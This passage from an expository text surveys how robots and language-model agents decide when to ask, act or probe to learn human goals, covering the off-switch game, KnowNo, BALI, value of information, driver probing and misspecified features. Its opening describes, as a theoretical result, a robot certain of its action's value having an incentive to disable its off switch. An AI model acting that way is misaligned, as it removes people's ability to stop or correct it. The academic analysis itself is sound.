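If the person always decides correctly, Δ for the sheet of notes is again 6 − 2 = 4, because the off switch serves the same purpose as a question. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative when the person decides rationally. It is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. This result requires the person's decision to be linked to U. If the switch were pressed at random, waiting could never be better than both of the other options.

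A robot that is certain of its action's value has no such incentive. Suppose it is sure that its action is worth 10 but expects the person to stop it by mistake one time in five. Waiting is then worth 8 on average, while disabling the switch is worth 10. A robot that assumes its written cost function is correct has this kind of certainty.

When the robot is uncertain and the person sometimes errs, the result depends on how large each effect is. If the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², then:

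Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction)

The term π′(U) measures how quickly the chance of permission rises as the action gets better. A correction is any decision by the person to overrule the robot's best guess. The first part of the formula is the benefit of having a person who responds to the action's value. The second is what the robot would lose if the person overruled it at random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The goal is clear and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

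Designers can't solve the problem just by making the robot extremely uncertain. In the paper's calculations, a robot that was more uncertain than its evidence justified had a stronger incentive to wait but was less useful, and it lost more usefulness when it had more actions to choose from. The model also assumes that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, learn about U from that source, and then decide for itself.

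### Asking when more than one option remains

To calculate the value of a question, a robot needs reliable probabilities. Language models can plan a robot's actions, but they are often confident when they are wrong. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, introduced a method called KnowNo that doesn't rely on the model's confidence being accurate. It works as follows:

1. A language model reads a description of the scene and the person's instruction, and writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The software adds option E, "an option not listed here".
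2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which step is right. The probabilities it assigns to the five letters serve as scores.
3. The software keeps every option that scores at or above a threshold.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks the person to choose among them.

The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method for building sets that contain the right answer at a chosen rate. The researchers collected 400 example scenarios, labelled the right option in each, and recorded the score the model gave it. For a target of 85%, the basic method ranks the scores from high to low and uses the 341st as the threshold. The right option then meets the threshold in about 85% of the examples, and should do so equally often in new scenarios of the same kind. The researchers lowered the threshold slightly in case the 400 examples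 were unrepresentative.

Suppose the threshold is 0.2 and someone tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave. There are two bowls on the counter, and the model gives the plastic one a score of 0.5 and the metal one 0.35. Both scores are above the threshold, so the robot asks which bowl the person means.

If a task has several steps, each example gets the score of its lowest-scoring correct step, so the guarantee covers the whole plan instead of each step separately. Labelling the examples took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for multi-step ones.

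Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on two real robots. One sorted toy food according to a person's partly stated preferences. The other handled ambiguous requests in an office kitchen, such as the one about the bowl. The researchers mainly compared KnowNo with a simpler rule that adds options in order of confidence until their total confidence passes a set level. They tuned this level so that both methods chose the right plan equally often.

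| Task and method | Right plan | Task completed | Steps with a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, KnowNo (target 75%) | 76% | 74% | 58% |
| Sorting, simpler rule | 76% | 72% | 72% |
| Sorting, never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo (target 85%) | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen, simpler rule | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen, never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

Asking helped a great deal in both settings, and KnowNo needed fewer questions than the simpler rule, though it still asked at least once in 92% of the sorting trials. The robot's plans still met the 85% target when the researchers replaced their main model, Google's PaLM 2, with OpenAI's GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 was weaker and tended to favour options D and E regardless of their content, so the robot had to ask more often, on 86% of the kitchen tasks.

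The kitchen results also show how little the guarantee covers. The robot chose the right plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of the tasks. The guarantee doesn't account for this gap because it assumes that the description of the scene is correct and that the robot can carry out its plan. It also assumes that new scenarios resemble the 400 examples and that the person always answers correctly, a limitation Terashima and colleagues also note. The 85% is an average, so a robot could reach it while failing most requests of some rare kind. Putting metal in a microwave also counts as one error, the same as putting a block on the wrong side of a bowl.

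Later work has tried to reduce the number of questions. When the target is high, many options pass the threshold, so the robot keeps asking for help. *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) fine-tunes the language model with an extra penalty when a wrong option passes along with the right one. The penalty doesn't apply if the right option fails to pass, so the model first learns to include the right option and then to exclude wrong ones. In a simulated grid world, the resulting planner needed less help than planners fine-tuned in other ways. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) surveys other successors, including one that separates ambiguous instructions from difficult tasks. The distinction is useful because the person can clear up an ambiguous instruction but may know no better than the robot how to do a difficult task.

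### Asking while the person is already cooking

KnowNo starts from an instruction. In a shared task, the person also keeps working, and the robot can learn from their actions without interrupting. Someone who says they want a sweet, healthy breakfast and then fetches oats is probably not making a smoothie. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) presents BALI, a system that combines evidence from what the person says and does to help them cook without a fixed list of recipes.

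After each of the person's actions, a language model updates a list of dishes the person might be making and scores how well each fits what they have said and done. The robot can then ask a question. Whether or not it asks, it looks a few steps ahead and takes the action that best supports the likely dishes. To decide whether to ask, BALI compares its uncertainty with the cost of interrupting. The cost is highest immediately after a question and falls steadily to a minimum:

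cost = C_max − (C_max − C_min) × (time since the last question / T)

Here T is the time the cost takes to reach its minimum, where it stays until the next question. BALI asks a question when its normalized entropy exceeds this cost. The normalized entropy is the entropy of BALI's belief divided by log n, where n is the number of possible dishes, and it ranges from 0 (certain) to 1 (all dishes equally likely).

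Suppose the robot gives four dishes probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, so the normalized entropy is 0.68. Suppose also that the cost of asking is 1.1 just after a question, 0.8 one step later, and 0.5 from the second step on. The robot stays silent after one step, because 0.68 is less than 0.8. If its belief hasn't changed one step later, it asks. It can never ask one question immediately after another, because normalized entropy can't exceed 1.

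The rule doesn't account for what the person is doing at that moment. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites older experiments in which the timing of an interruption affected how well people did a task, and others that measured how long people took to recover from a badly timed one. A cost that depends only on the time since the last question is the same whether the person is waiting for water to boil or draining hot pasta.

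Once BALI has decided to ask, it picks the question expected to reduce the entropy most. For simplicity, it assumes that all answers are equally likely, which can distort its comparison of questions. In the example, a question that separates the most likely dish from the other three would reduce entropy by an expected 0.88 bits, but BALI would estimate 0.56.

Ghose and colleagues ran 967 simulated cooking sessions, based on 30 recipes averaging about 23 steps. The robot had the full list of recipes in the closed condition but didn't know them in the open condition. The table shows how many unnecessary steps each method added and how often its top guess about the dish was right.

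| Method | Extra steps, open | Right guess, open | Extra steps, closed | Right guess, closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small language model alone | 13.09 | 56.4% | 6.20 | 53.5% |
| Large language model alone | 11.40 | 45.4% | 6.21 | 51.2% |
| Person's actions only | 11.75 | 49.8% | 2.12 | – |
| GOOD, which uses dialogue only | 13.44 | 56.7% | 4.98 | 49.1% |
| BALI without questions | 4.90 | 57.5% | 1.92 | 62.5% |
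| BALI with questions, small model | 4.10 | 75.2% | 1.64 | 64.0% |
| BALI with questions, large model | 3.12 | 78.9% | – | – |

Most of the reduction in extra steps came from combining words with actions and planning ahead, before BALI asked any questions. Questions mainly improved the robot's guesses about the dish. In the open condition, it asked only about two per session. In the closed condition, questions helped little unless the robot also had many worked examples of how to cook each recipe. With those examples, asking roughly one question per session raised the share of correct guesses from 68% to 95% and eliminated the few remaining extra steps. Questions seem to help most when the robot can reliably connect the answer to a goal.

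One of the paper's results is hard to reconcile with BALI's reported accuracy of 75–79%. When BALI could ask questions in the open condition, its last wrong guess reportedly came 6–7% of the way through a session. If it made no wrong guesses after that point, it would be right at least 93% of the time.

The simulated cooks never made mistakes or changed their minds. The researchers also ran three trials with a real arm and members of their own research group, who said each action aloud so that the robot could follow. In one trial, the participant asked for something healthy and started gathering vegetables. The robot asked whether they would use the pan or the bowl. The participant answered "the bowl", and the robot helped make a salad, with one step that the participant marked as a mistake. The robot took 12 to 14 seconds to decide on each step, long enough to disrupt real cooking.

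### Uncertainty that doesn't matter

Ghose and colleagues say that BALI asks when the expected information gain outweighs the cost of interrupting, but their formula uses entropy, which measures the robot's total uncertainty rather than the part an answer would remove. Using information gain would fix this, but a more basic problem is that neither measure accounts for what the robot will do with the answer.

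Suppose four pasta dishes are equally likely and all of them start with boiling water. Entropy is at its maximum, but the robot should fill the pot whatever the person would answer. It can ask about the sauce later, unless the person has already revealed the choice by reaching for the tomatoes. Now suppose the robot is 95% sure that an action is worth +10 but sees a 5% chance that it is worth −100. The table compares these cases with the sheet of notes.

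| Situation | Normalized entropy | Value without asking | Value after asking | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boil water (+10) for one of four pasta dishes | 1.00 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Sheet of notes: +10 (60%) or −10 (40%) | 0.97 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Risky action: +10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 0.29 | 4.5 | 9.5 | 5 |

A robot that asks whenever the normalized entropy is above 0.5 would ask about the pasta and take the risk without asking. With a penalty of 1 per question, a robot that uses the value of information would ask about the risk and not about the pasta. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) shows more generally that a fixed probability threshold isn't guaranteed to be the best rule, and notes that an answer can also be useful because it grants permission. A robot may be sure that someone wants their old medicines thrown out and still need their consent. People may weigh questions in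 a similar way. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) proposes that they ask when their best available action could turn out much worse than what they would do with full information.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) builds this calculation into language-model agents. The model lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability. It proposes several multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions, simulates the answers, and calculates how much each question would improve its final choice on average. The agent asks the best question only if this improvement is greater than the cost of asking. The tests included guessing an animal, where a correct answer was worth 1, and diagnosing a disease, where it was worth 10. The method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task, model and cost, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives separately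 for each setting.

Unlike a simple entropy rule, the calculation requires the robot to know how good or bad each outcome would be, which is often what it is trying to find out. If its reward function gives the laptop no weight, the robot will calculate that asking about the laptop has no value.

### When a correction is cheaper than a question

Sometimes the best way for a robot to find out what someone wants is to act and let the person object. Suppose it is 70% sure that someone wants red sauce, bringing the right sauce is worth 10 points, and asking subtracts 1 point. Asking first is then worth 9. If the robot fetches the red sauce without asking and the person can send it back for a 2-point penalty, acting is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4, so the robot shouldn't ask. If the penalty is 5 points, acting is worth only 8.5 and the robot should ask. It should also ask if it has to pour the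 sauce into the pan, where nobody can correct the mistake, because acting is then worth only 7.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) treats the conversation as an assistance game. It compares the value of asking with the value of acting, including anything the agent would learn from such corrections. In a test where an agent answered ambiguous questions and users could correct it afterwards, the method often estimated no benefit from asking first.

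They also tested it on planning household tasks to suit a person's preferences, this time without corrections. It satisfied 56–59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and it asked about five times fewer questions. It also did about 6 percentage points better than an agent that always asked. Whether it is better to ask or to act without asking depends on how much people mind being asked or having to correct a mistake, and these tests don't show that because language models played the users.

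### Questions that pay off on later days

An answer can remain useful after the task is finished. If a robot helps the same person every morning, asking on Monday how they like their coffee may reduce the number of questions it needs to ask later in the week. *PACT* (He, Li et al., 2026) studies this with a simulated household robot that helps people over five to nine days, with 12 opportunities to help each day. At each opportunity, the robot can ask what the person is trying to do, what help they need, or both. It stores the answers for later, and it can ask only a limited number of questions.

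The main version learns when to ask by reinforcement learning. It receives these rewards, where c is the cost of asking:

| | Question needed | Question not needed |
|---|---|---|
| Robot asks | 1 − c | −c |
| Robot doesn't ask | −1 | 1 |

If the probability that a question is needed is p and the penalty for asking is c, the robot earns p − c on average by asking and 1 − 2p by staying silent, so asking is better when p is above (1 + c)/3. With a penalty of 0.2, the robot should ask when there is more than a 40% chance that a question is needed. Even with no penalty, it should ask only when p is above a third, because in the table it earns a reward for correctly staying silent.

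He and colleagues compared this version with seven other ways of deciding when to ask and with robots that never asked. Robots that could ask were generally better at identifying both what the person intended and what help they needed, especially when the person or the home changed from day to day. Asking more often was not always better. A language model with two worked examples in its prompt was accurate but asked the most questions. The reinforcement-learning version, and another trained to weigh the burden of asking against the harm of an error, were about as good with fewer questions. These two often asked a lot at first and less later, as their history with the person grew.

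The researchers compare methods by a single number, accuracy divided by 1 plus the average number of questions per step. This penalizes questions heavily. A robot that never asks and is right 60% of the time scores 0.60. One that asks on every second step and is right 80% of the time scores 0.53, and it would have to be right 90% of the time to reach 0.60. Whether the extra correct actions are worth the interruptions depends on the robot's task, which the measure does not include.

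The simulation also makes questions look more useful than they would be in a real home, because when the robot asked, it received the simulated person's true intention or need. Real people give incomplete answers, and they may not know in the morning what they will want at noon.

### Goals that nobody states

All these methods require the robot to recognize that the person might want something they haven't said. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a bank's chatbot to pay the rent. The chatbot pays at once from the user's current account and overdraws it. The user had assumed it would pay by credit card at the end of the month. The chatbot might have asked how to pay, but only if it had considered that the user had a particular method in mind.

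Sikes and Sreedharan used 500 planning problems from five standard domains to test whether language models can detect such hidden goals. In one block-stacking problem, the person wants block 5 on block 1, block 3 on block 4, and block 2 in the robot's hand, but has mentioned only the first goal. The model also receives the plan that the person expects the robot to follow. This plan contains clues to the other goals, but it is based on the person's false beliefs about where things are at the start.

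In the first experiment, the researchers asked each model to name all the person's goals, and none asked a question first. This is weak evidence that models don't ask, because the prompt requested an answer. In the second experiment, the researchers told the models to write questions, had another language model answer them as the person would, and then asked for the goals again. The table shows how often two of the models named every goal without adding any false ones.

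| Planning domain | Gemma, no questions | Gemma, with answers | Qwen, no questions | Qwen, with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 13% | 42% | 19% | 27% |
| Making sandwiches | 20% | 18% | 24% | 13% |
| Truck deliveries | 31% | 32% | 39% | 31% |
| Planetary rovers | 22% | 21% | 52% | 37% |
| Satellites | 4% | 8% | 12% | 11% |

Answers clearly helped both models with stacking blocks, but Qwen did worse with them in the other four domains. With a second wording of the prompt, answers improved Gemma's results in all five domains and Qwen's in three. Part of the problem was that the models inferred too much from the answers. With the first wording, Qwen added false goals to 11% of its responses before asking questions and to 36% afterwards.

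The simulated person was also unreliable. It sometimes listed all the goals, which left the model nothing to work out, and sometimes said wrongly that it had stated them all. The results therefore depend on the quality of its answers as well as the models' ability to ask questions. Gemma and Qwen are fairly small open models, with 26 and 27 billion parameters, and the researchers have yet to test larger commercial ones.

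Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning models generally asked for clarification less often when given more reasoning effort per request, so better reasoning may not make models ask more questions.

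## Acting in order to find out what a person wants

An autonomous car can't ask the driver in the next lane a question, but it can drift slightly towards the lane line and see whether the driver slows down. This method builds on a simpler one, in which the robot learns from whatever people happen to do.

### What each action reveals

Passive goal inference applies Bayes' rule to a person's ordinary actions:

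new P(goal) ∝ old P(goal) × P(action | situation, goal)

Each action a person takes shifts the robot's belief towards the goals that would make that action sensible. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a kitchen where a person and a robot take turns. The 30 recipes include plain oatmeal (water, oats and salt) and plain parfait (yogurt, oats and sugar).

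Suppose the robot considers parfait and oatmeal equally likely, and a person making either one fetches oats first a third of the time. If the person fetches oats first, Bayes' rule multiplies both probabilities by the same number, so the robot's belief stays at 50–50. Suppose also that a person making parfait fetches sugar first a third of the time, while a person making oatmeal does so by mistake 2% of the time. If the person fetches sugar first, the probability of parfait rises to about 94%.

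A robot that only watches has to wait for a step where the possible goals require different actions. Ghose and colleagues call these steps critical decision points. When recipes share many steps, the first critical decision point may come late, and by then the robot may already have fetched the wrong things.

Watching can also make a robot confident of something false. Wang, Lyu and Dolan (2023), in *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents*, simulated a driver who wanted to go at 25 metres per second but was stuck behind an autonomous car travelling at 20. After 50 seconds of watching, the car's best estimate of the driver's desired speed was 19.86. A second version of the car alternated five seconds of watching with five seconds of probing, and its estimate reached 23.56. While probing, it chose the actions it expected to change its belief the most. The difference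 between the estimates mattered because the car was meant to help drivers into the faster lane if they wanted to exceed 23 metres per second.

### Adding information to the objective

Wang and colleagues built on a method from Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*. The car has a belief about what type of driver it is facing, such as attentive or distracted. For each plan it considers, a response model predicts how each type would react. The car then chooses the plan with the highest score:

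score = expected information gain + λ × ordinary reward

The ordinary reward covers things like avoiding collisions. The weight λ sets how much this reward counts relative to information, so the car probes more when λ is smaller. The car carries out the first action of its plan, updates its belief from the driver's reaction, and plans again.

Suppose the car considers both types equally likely and compares two actions.

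| | Stay in lane | Nudge towards the line |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an attentive driver slows down | 2% | 80% |
| Chance that a distracted driver slows down | 2% | 10% |
| Probability of "attentive" if the driver slows down | 50% | 89% |
| Probability of "attentive" if the driver doesn't | 50% | 18% |
| Expected information gain | 0 bits | 0.40 bits |

The car learns nothing by staying in the lane, because both types react the same way, but it can learn from the nudge because they react to it differently.

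### Nudging, braking and inching forward

Sadigh and colleagues tested three situations, in which the car nudged into the lane of a driver beside it, braked slightly in front of a driver behind it, or inched into an intersection. They learned a general driver model from demonstrations, then created the distracted version by lowering the model's weight on avoiding collisions. With simulated drivers who followed these models exactly, the probing car estimated the driver's type more accurately than a passive car in every situation, and the passive car sometimes identified the wrong type.

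Eight people aged 21 to 26 then drove in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Each faced both cars, once while paying attention and once while playing a phone game. Across both cars, the average probability assigned to "attentive" was 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones. The probing car's probabilities were significantly closer to the truth than the other car's in both conditions (p < 0.0001).

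The study shows that real people's reactions can reveal whether they are paying attention, but the car's task was fairly easy. The instructions created two very different groups, and the car had to choose between only two types. A driver who glances at a map now and then would be harder to classify.

The car also changed its behaviour as it learned. When drivers were distracted, it moved back into its own lane, braked less, or backed away from the intersection. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* reports that probing made the car more efficient as well as better informed, and that the method could also estimate drivers' intentions. In one simulation, the car slowed down and made room to test whether a driver wanted to merge. The driver began to move over and finished the merge sooner than with a passive car, although the car had no reward for helping.

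More recent work suggests that failing to probe can be dangerous too. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) describes a merging test in which two comparison planners overestimated the chance that an approaching vehicle would yield, and crashed. The probing planner first tested whether neighbouring vehicles would cooperate, then merged successfully.

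### Probing in kitchens and crowds

Ghose and colleagues' robot finds out what a person wants by giving help that suits more than one goal. Suppose the ingredients on the counter fit both a salad and a stew. The robot fetches the remaining ingredients that the two dishes share, but doesn't put anything in the bowl or the pan. The person's next step is then to put the kale in one or the other, which reveals more about which dish they want.

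To find such actions, the robot looks four moves ahead and scores each possible future on how many recipes its own actions would suit and how much the sequence would change its belief about the dish. The researchers compared this method with three others in simulated sessions that needed 18.7 steps on average.

| Method | Average extra steps |
|---|---|
| Critical decision points, using the history of actions | 0.70 |
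| Information gain, adapted from Sadigh and colleagues | 7.02 |
| Critical decision points, ignoring the history | 9.46 |
| Bayesian Delegation, which infers goals but doesn't steer towards revealing steps | 11.0 |

The information-gain robot did badly because it took specific actions too early. In a trial with a real robot arm, it fetched an onion when the person was making a smoothie. The new method needed one extra step in one real trial and three in the other, while the other methods needed seven to ten. However, one of the researchers played the cook in both trials, and the simulated cooks followed the same recipe models the researchers had used to train the robot's goal predictor.

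A robot can also use the same idea against someone who is hiding their goal. In a game of hide-and-seek, a seeker robot showed itself so that the hider would flee towards a place where the possible escape routes split. It then moved out of sight and watched which route the hider took. In 30 trials with real robots, it caught the hider in 27 steps on average, 24 fewer than a robot that only tried to get closer. A researcher again controlled the hider and followed one of the strategies the seeker already knew.

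*Internal State Estimation in Groups via Active Information Gathering* (Ji, Pan and colleagues, 2025) extended probing to groups of pedestrians. The robot moves among people to provoke reactions, which it uses to estimate three personality traits: psychoticism, extraversion and neuroticism. In simulation, probing lowered the error by 29.2% and the robot's uncertainty by 79.9% compared with passive watching. These measures aren't directly comparable, but the larger drop in uncertainty is a reason to check whether the robot becomes confident faster than it becomes accurate.

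Ji and colleagues also ran two studies with typical adults and a preliminary one in which autistic participants played a computer version. The robot's estimates differed between autistic and non-autistic participants. This difference is far from enough to diagnose autism, particularly since the model assumes that personality is the only hidden influence on how people walk.

### Risk to people who did not agree to it

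Unlike participants in a simulator, other drivers on a real road haven't volunteered to be probed, and Sadigh and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether people would accept it. A nudge identifies distracted drivers by their failure to react, so it is most dangerous for the drivers it is meant to detect. The ordinary reward is supposed to prevent harm, but in experiments with this approach, Sadigh found that the reward sometimes let the car get dangerously close to another vehicle or even hit it.

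The danger of a probe depends on the situation. *Guided Exploration of Human Intentions for Human-Robot Interaction* (2018) tested three driving scenarios in which the car started with plenty of room or at low speed. A car that probed was more efficient than one that waited, and had almost no near misses. In three other scenarios, the car started close to the other vehicle and at high speed. Unrestricted probing then led to significantly more near misses than a guided version, which did not probe under those conditions. *When to Probe and When to Act* (2026) continues this work with a controller that adapts to risk.

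Counting near misses doesn't measure annoyance. Someone who brakes for a car that was only testing them loses time for nothing, and the formula for the score ignores this unless the ordinary reward includes the effect on the other driver. Ji and colleagues made their robot less aggressive to make people more comfortable, and they describe a trade-off between comfort and information. The trade-off isn't always severe, because making room for a driver or fetching a shared ingredient can reveal a goal while helping the person. A planner should prefer such probes when they are almost as informative as the alternatives.

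### When the probe causes what it measures

A probe can also change what the robot is trying to measure. Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, discusses this problem for vehicles that talk to their drivers, and distinguishes behaviour that an interaction reveals from behaviour that it induces. In one example, the driver is watching a film when the vehicle nears roadworks and asks them to stop watching and check the road. The driver glances up and says they are ready. The glance may show that the driver understands the situation, or only that they did what the vehicle asked.

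The same distinction applies to a nudge, which may make a distracted driver look up. In the example with the table, suppose it does so for 30% of distracted drivers, who then react like attentive ones. A driver who slows down then has a 94% chance of being attentive now, but only a 72% chance of having been attentive before the nudge. The 94% matters for a merge in the next second, and the 72% for predicting how the driver will behave once the surprise wears off. The original calculation gave 89%, which is too low for the merge and too high for the prediction.

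Probing may also have longer-lasting effects. Sadigh and colleagues assume that a driver's type stays fixed, but they note that probing might make a defensive driver more aggressive. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017) raises the question of what happens if people know the robot is learning. A driver who knows that the car backs away from distracted people has a reason to pretend not to notice the car. In an assistance game, the person and the robot share a reward, so the person has an incentive to teach the robot, but strangers in traffic may not have that incentive.

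Feng suggests that models of a driver should account for both the action the vehicle might take and the interaction that came before. Feng also suggests that researchers test these models on kinds of interaction that weren't in the training data, and measure separately whether drivers understand the road ahead. The paper analyzes earlier research, so it doesn't show how much these changes would improve predictions.

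### A weight that somebody has to write

The method is meant to help a robot learn about people, but it depends on another number chosen by hand. Sadigh and colleagues set λ by experiment, as did Wang and colleagues. Ghose and colleagues gave the two parts of their robot's score weights of 1 and 10. *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026) also includes a weight for probing.

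The weight λ is hard to set because it converts between bits of information and points of reward. If the nudge in the table lowers the ordinary reward by 3 points, the car will nudge when λ is below about 0.13. If λ is 0.1 and an engineer multiplies all the rewards by ten, the car stops nudging, even though the rewards still rank every outcome in the same order.

The value of information avoids this problem by measuring everything in points. Suppose merging is worth +10 if the driver is attentive and −100 if they are distracted, and staying put is worth 0. If the driver slows down for one nudge, merging is still worth about −2, so the car should stay put. If the driver slows down for two nudges and the reactions are independent, merging is worth about +8. But the chance of seeing both reactions is only 32.5%, so the plan is worth 2.7 points on average before subtracting the nudges. The first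 nudge alone takes away 3 points, and a second, if the car tries it, takes away another 3. The car therefore shouldn't probe, even though a nudge scores better with λ at 0.1.

Sadigh and colleagues recognize that an ideal planner would work out such trade-offs itself by solving a partially observable Markov decision process, a model of sequential decisions in which part of the state is hidden. This takes too much computation for a continuous driving problem, so they reward information directly and don't claim that the result is the best overall plan. Even the ideal planner would need a measure of how bad it is to startle another driver.

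### Movements and spoken questions

Probing is most useful when the robot can't talk to the person, as with drivers in other cars, or when the person wants to hide the answer. Ghose and colleagues add that speech may interrupt another conversation and that some disabilities make it hard to use. Spoken requests can also leave out many details. Someone who asks for oatmeal hasn't said whether to use milk or water, or which toppings to prepare, and asking about each one would be a burden.

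If the person can answer, a spoken question is often quicker. Participants in Kwon and colleagues' study typically answered a yes-or-no question in under three seconds, whereas Wang and colleagues' car needed 50 seconds to estimate one driver's preferred speed. At its best, the BALI cooking system eliminated extra steps by asking about one question per session. Ghose and colleagues' silent robot came close, with 0.70 extra steps, but the tests used different simulated cooks, so they don't show which method is better.

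A question is usually safer as well, since the robot can wait for the answer before it moves. Feng points out that it is not safer when answering takes attention the person needs for something else, such as taking over the steering.

The better choice also depends on what the robot needs to know. A passenger can say they like assertive driving, which a car would take a long time to infer from their behaviour. But people can't reliably report whether they are ready to take control, so the car also needs evidence from what they do.

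## When the robot's assumptions about the person are wrong

Whether a robot asks questions, watches or probes, it has to interpret what people do. To do this, it needs a list of features they may care about and a model of how they choose. If either is wrong, even careful answers can lead the robot to a false conclusion, and further answers can make it more certain of it.

### A feature missing from the list

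Suppose someone wants a robot arm to keep hot coffee away from their body and doesn't care about the laptop beside them. The robot's features include distance to the laptop but not to the person. It considers two weights for the laptop feature equally likely, 1 or 0 per unit of distance. In each query, trajectory A passes one unit further from the laptop than trajectory B. Because the person sits next to the laptop, A also passes further from the person, which makes A better for them by 2 points.

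The person therefore picks A about 88% of the time. In the robot's model, someone who cares about the laptop would pick A 73% of the time, and someone who doesn't would pick it 50% of the time. After the person picks A in nine of ten queries, the robot is 94% sure that the person cares about the laptop. After 18 of 20, it is 99.6% sure. If the laptop later moves to the far end of the table, the robot will carry the coffee close to the person to avoid the laptop.

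Queries in which A is further from the laptop but closer to the person would expose the mistake. If the robot asks ten of these after the first ten, and the person rejects A in nine of them, the probability falls to about 8%. But the robot's model includes only the distance to the laptop, so both kinds of query have the same information gain, and the robot has no reason to prefer the kind that would expose the mistake.

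Even if a robot keeps a probability for every objective on its list instead of a single best guess, it can't tell from those probabilities whether any of the objectives fits the person well. The probabilities have to add up to 1, so they only show which objective fits best compared with the others. An underspecified feature is easier to deal with, because the listed objectives already include it and the robot can ask about it.

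### Learning less when nothing fits

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, developed a way for a robot to check whether a person's push makes sense under any objective it can represent. Designers usually fix β, the reliability setting in the noisy-choice model, in advance. Here, the robot estimates it from each push:

estimated β = k / (2 × (‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

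The push, u, is a set of k torques on the robot's joints. u\* is the smallest push that would have changed the listed features by the same amount. If the person pushed much harder than necessary, they were probably trying to change something else.

Suppose a person pushes a seven-jointed arm sideways, away from their body, and the cup also drops slightly. The robot's only feature is the cup's height, and a small push straight down would have lowered the cup just as much. If the squared effort was 10 for the actual push and 3 for the smallest one, the estimate is 7 / (2 × (10 − 3)) = 0.5. If the person had pushed almost straight down, with a squared effort of 3.5, the estimate would have been 7 / (2 × (3.5 − 3)) = 7.

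The robot then updates its weights:

new w = old w + α × q × (φ(pushed trajectory) − φ(planned trajectory))

This is Losey and colleagues' rule with an extra factor, q, which is roughly the probability that the push concerned a listed feature. The robot learns from the push as before when q is 1 and keeps its old weights when q is 0.

To find out which values of β to expect, the researchers asked 12 people to correct a robot arm carrying a cup. Participants tried to change the cup's distance from the table, its distance from their body, or its angle. The researchers then analysed the same pushes with different features on the robot's list. Estimates of β were significantly higher when the list included the feature the person was correcting (p = 0.0017). Pushes meant to correct a missing feature still noticeably changed the listed ones, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned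 things people didn't intend to teach it.

In a second study, 12 people corrected an arm that carried the cup too high or at the wrong angle. In two of the four tasks, the robot's list lacked the relevant feature, and the new rule brought the arm's features significantly closer to those of the ideal trajectory than the old rule did (p = 0.001). In the other two, the rules performed about equally well. Participants noticed less unintended learning with the new rule, but they didn't rate the robot as significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. This makes sense, since a robot that ignores a push about the cup's angle makes fewer unwanted changes to its other behavior but still doesn't hold the cup upright.

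Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, extended the method to demonstrations. The robot held a joint belief over 19 sets of weights and nine values of β. Its features were the efficiency of the movement, the distance to the table and the distance to a laptop. Twelve people guided the arm by hand, with these results:

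| What participants tried to do | On the robot's list? | What the robot inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the laptop | Yes | The right weights with a high β, from 10 of 12 demonstrations |
| Keep the cup away from their body | No | No clear favourite, low β |
| The same, from a different starting position | No | From some demonstrations, "avoid the laptop" with a high β; from others, no clear favourite |
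| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | Unclear from one demonstration, right from all 12 together |

The third row shows the mistake from the laptop example, this time with real people. Estimating β doesn't prevent it, because avoiding the laptop explains those demonstrations well. The fourth row shows the opposite error. The robot's formula adds up the distance to the table over the whole path, so the ideal demonstration lowers the cup immediately. Most people lowered it gradually, which the robot interpreted as noise.

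A low β can therefore mean that a feature is missing, that the designer defined a feature differently from how people understand it, or that people don't choose as the model assumes. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of choice. Either problem is harder to detect when the reward function is more flexible, because some setting of it will fit almost any single demonstration. The robot then needs many varied demonstrations before it can tell that no setting fits them all.

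When β is low, the robot can ignore the input or stop and ask for clarification. Ideally, it would also add the missing feature to its list, but a single correction contains too little information for that. A person can teach a new feature by demonstrating the feature itself instead of the task. To teach closeness to their body, for example, they guide the arm from right beside them, where closeness matters most, to a place where it no longer matters. The software trains a neural network to give values that fall steadily along the path. Twenty points on the path provide 190 ordered pairs, compared with one from a comparison query. The network's output becomes a new feature, and the robot can learn its weight in the usual way. This works only if the person realizes what is missing and the robot's sensors can detect it.

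### A wrong model of how people choose

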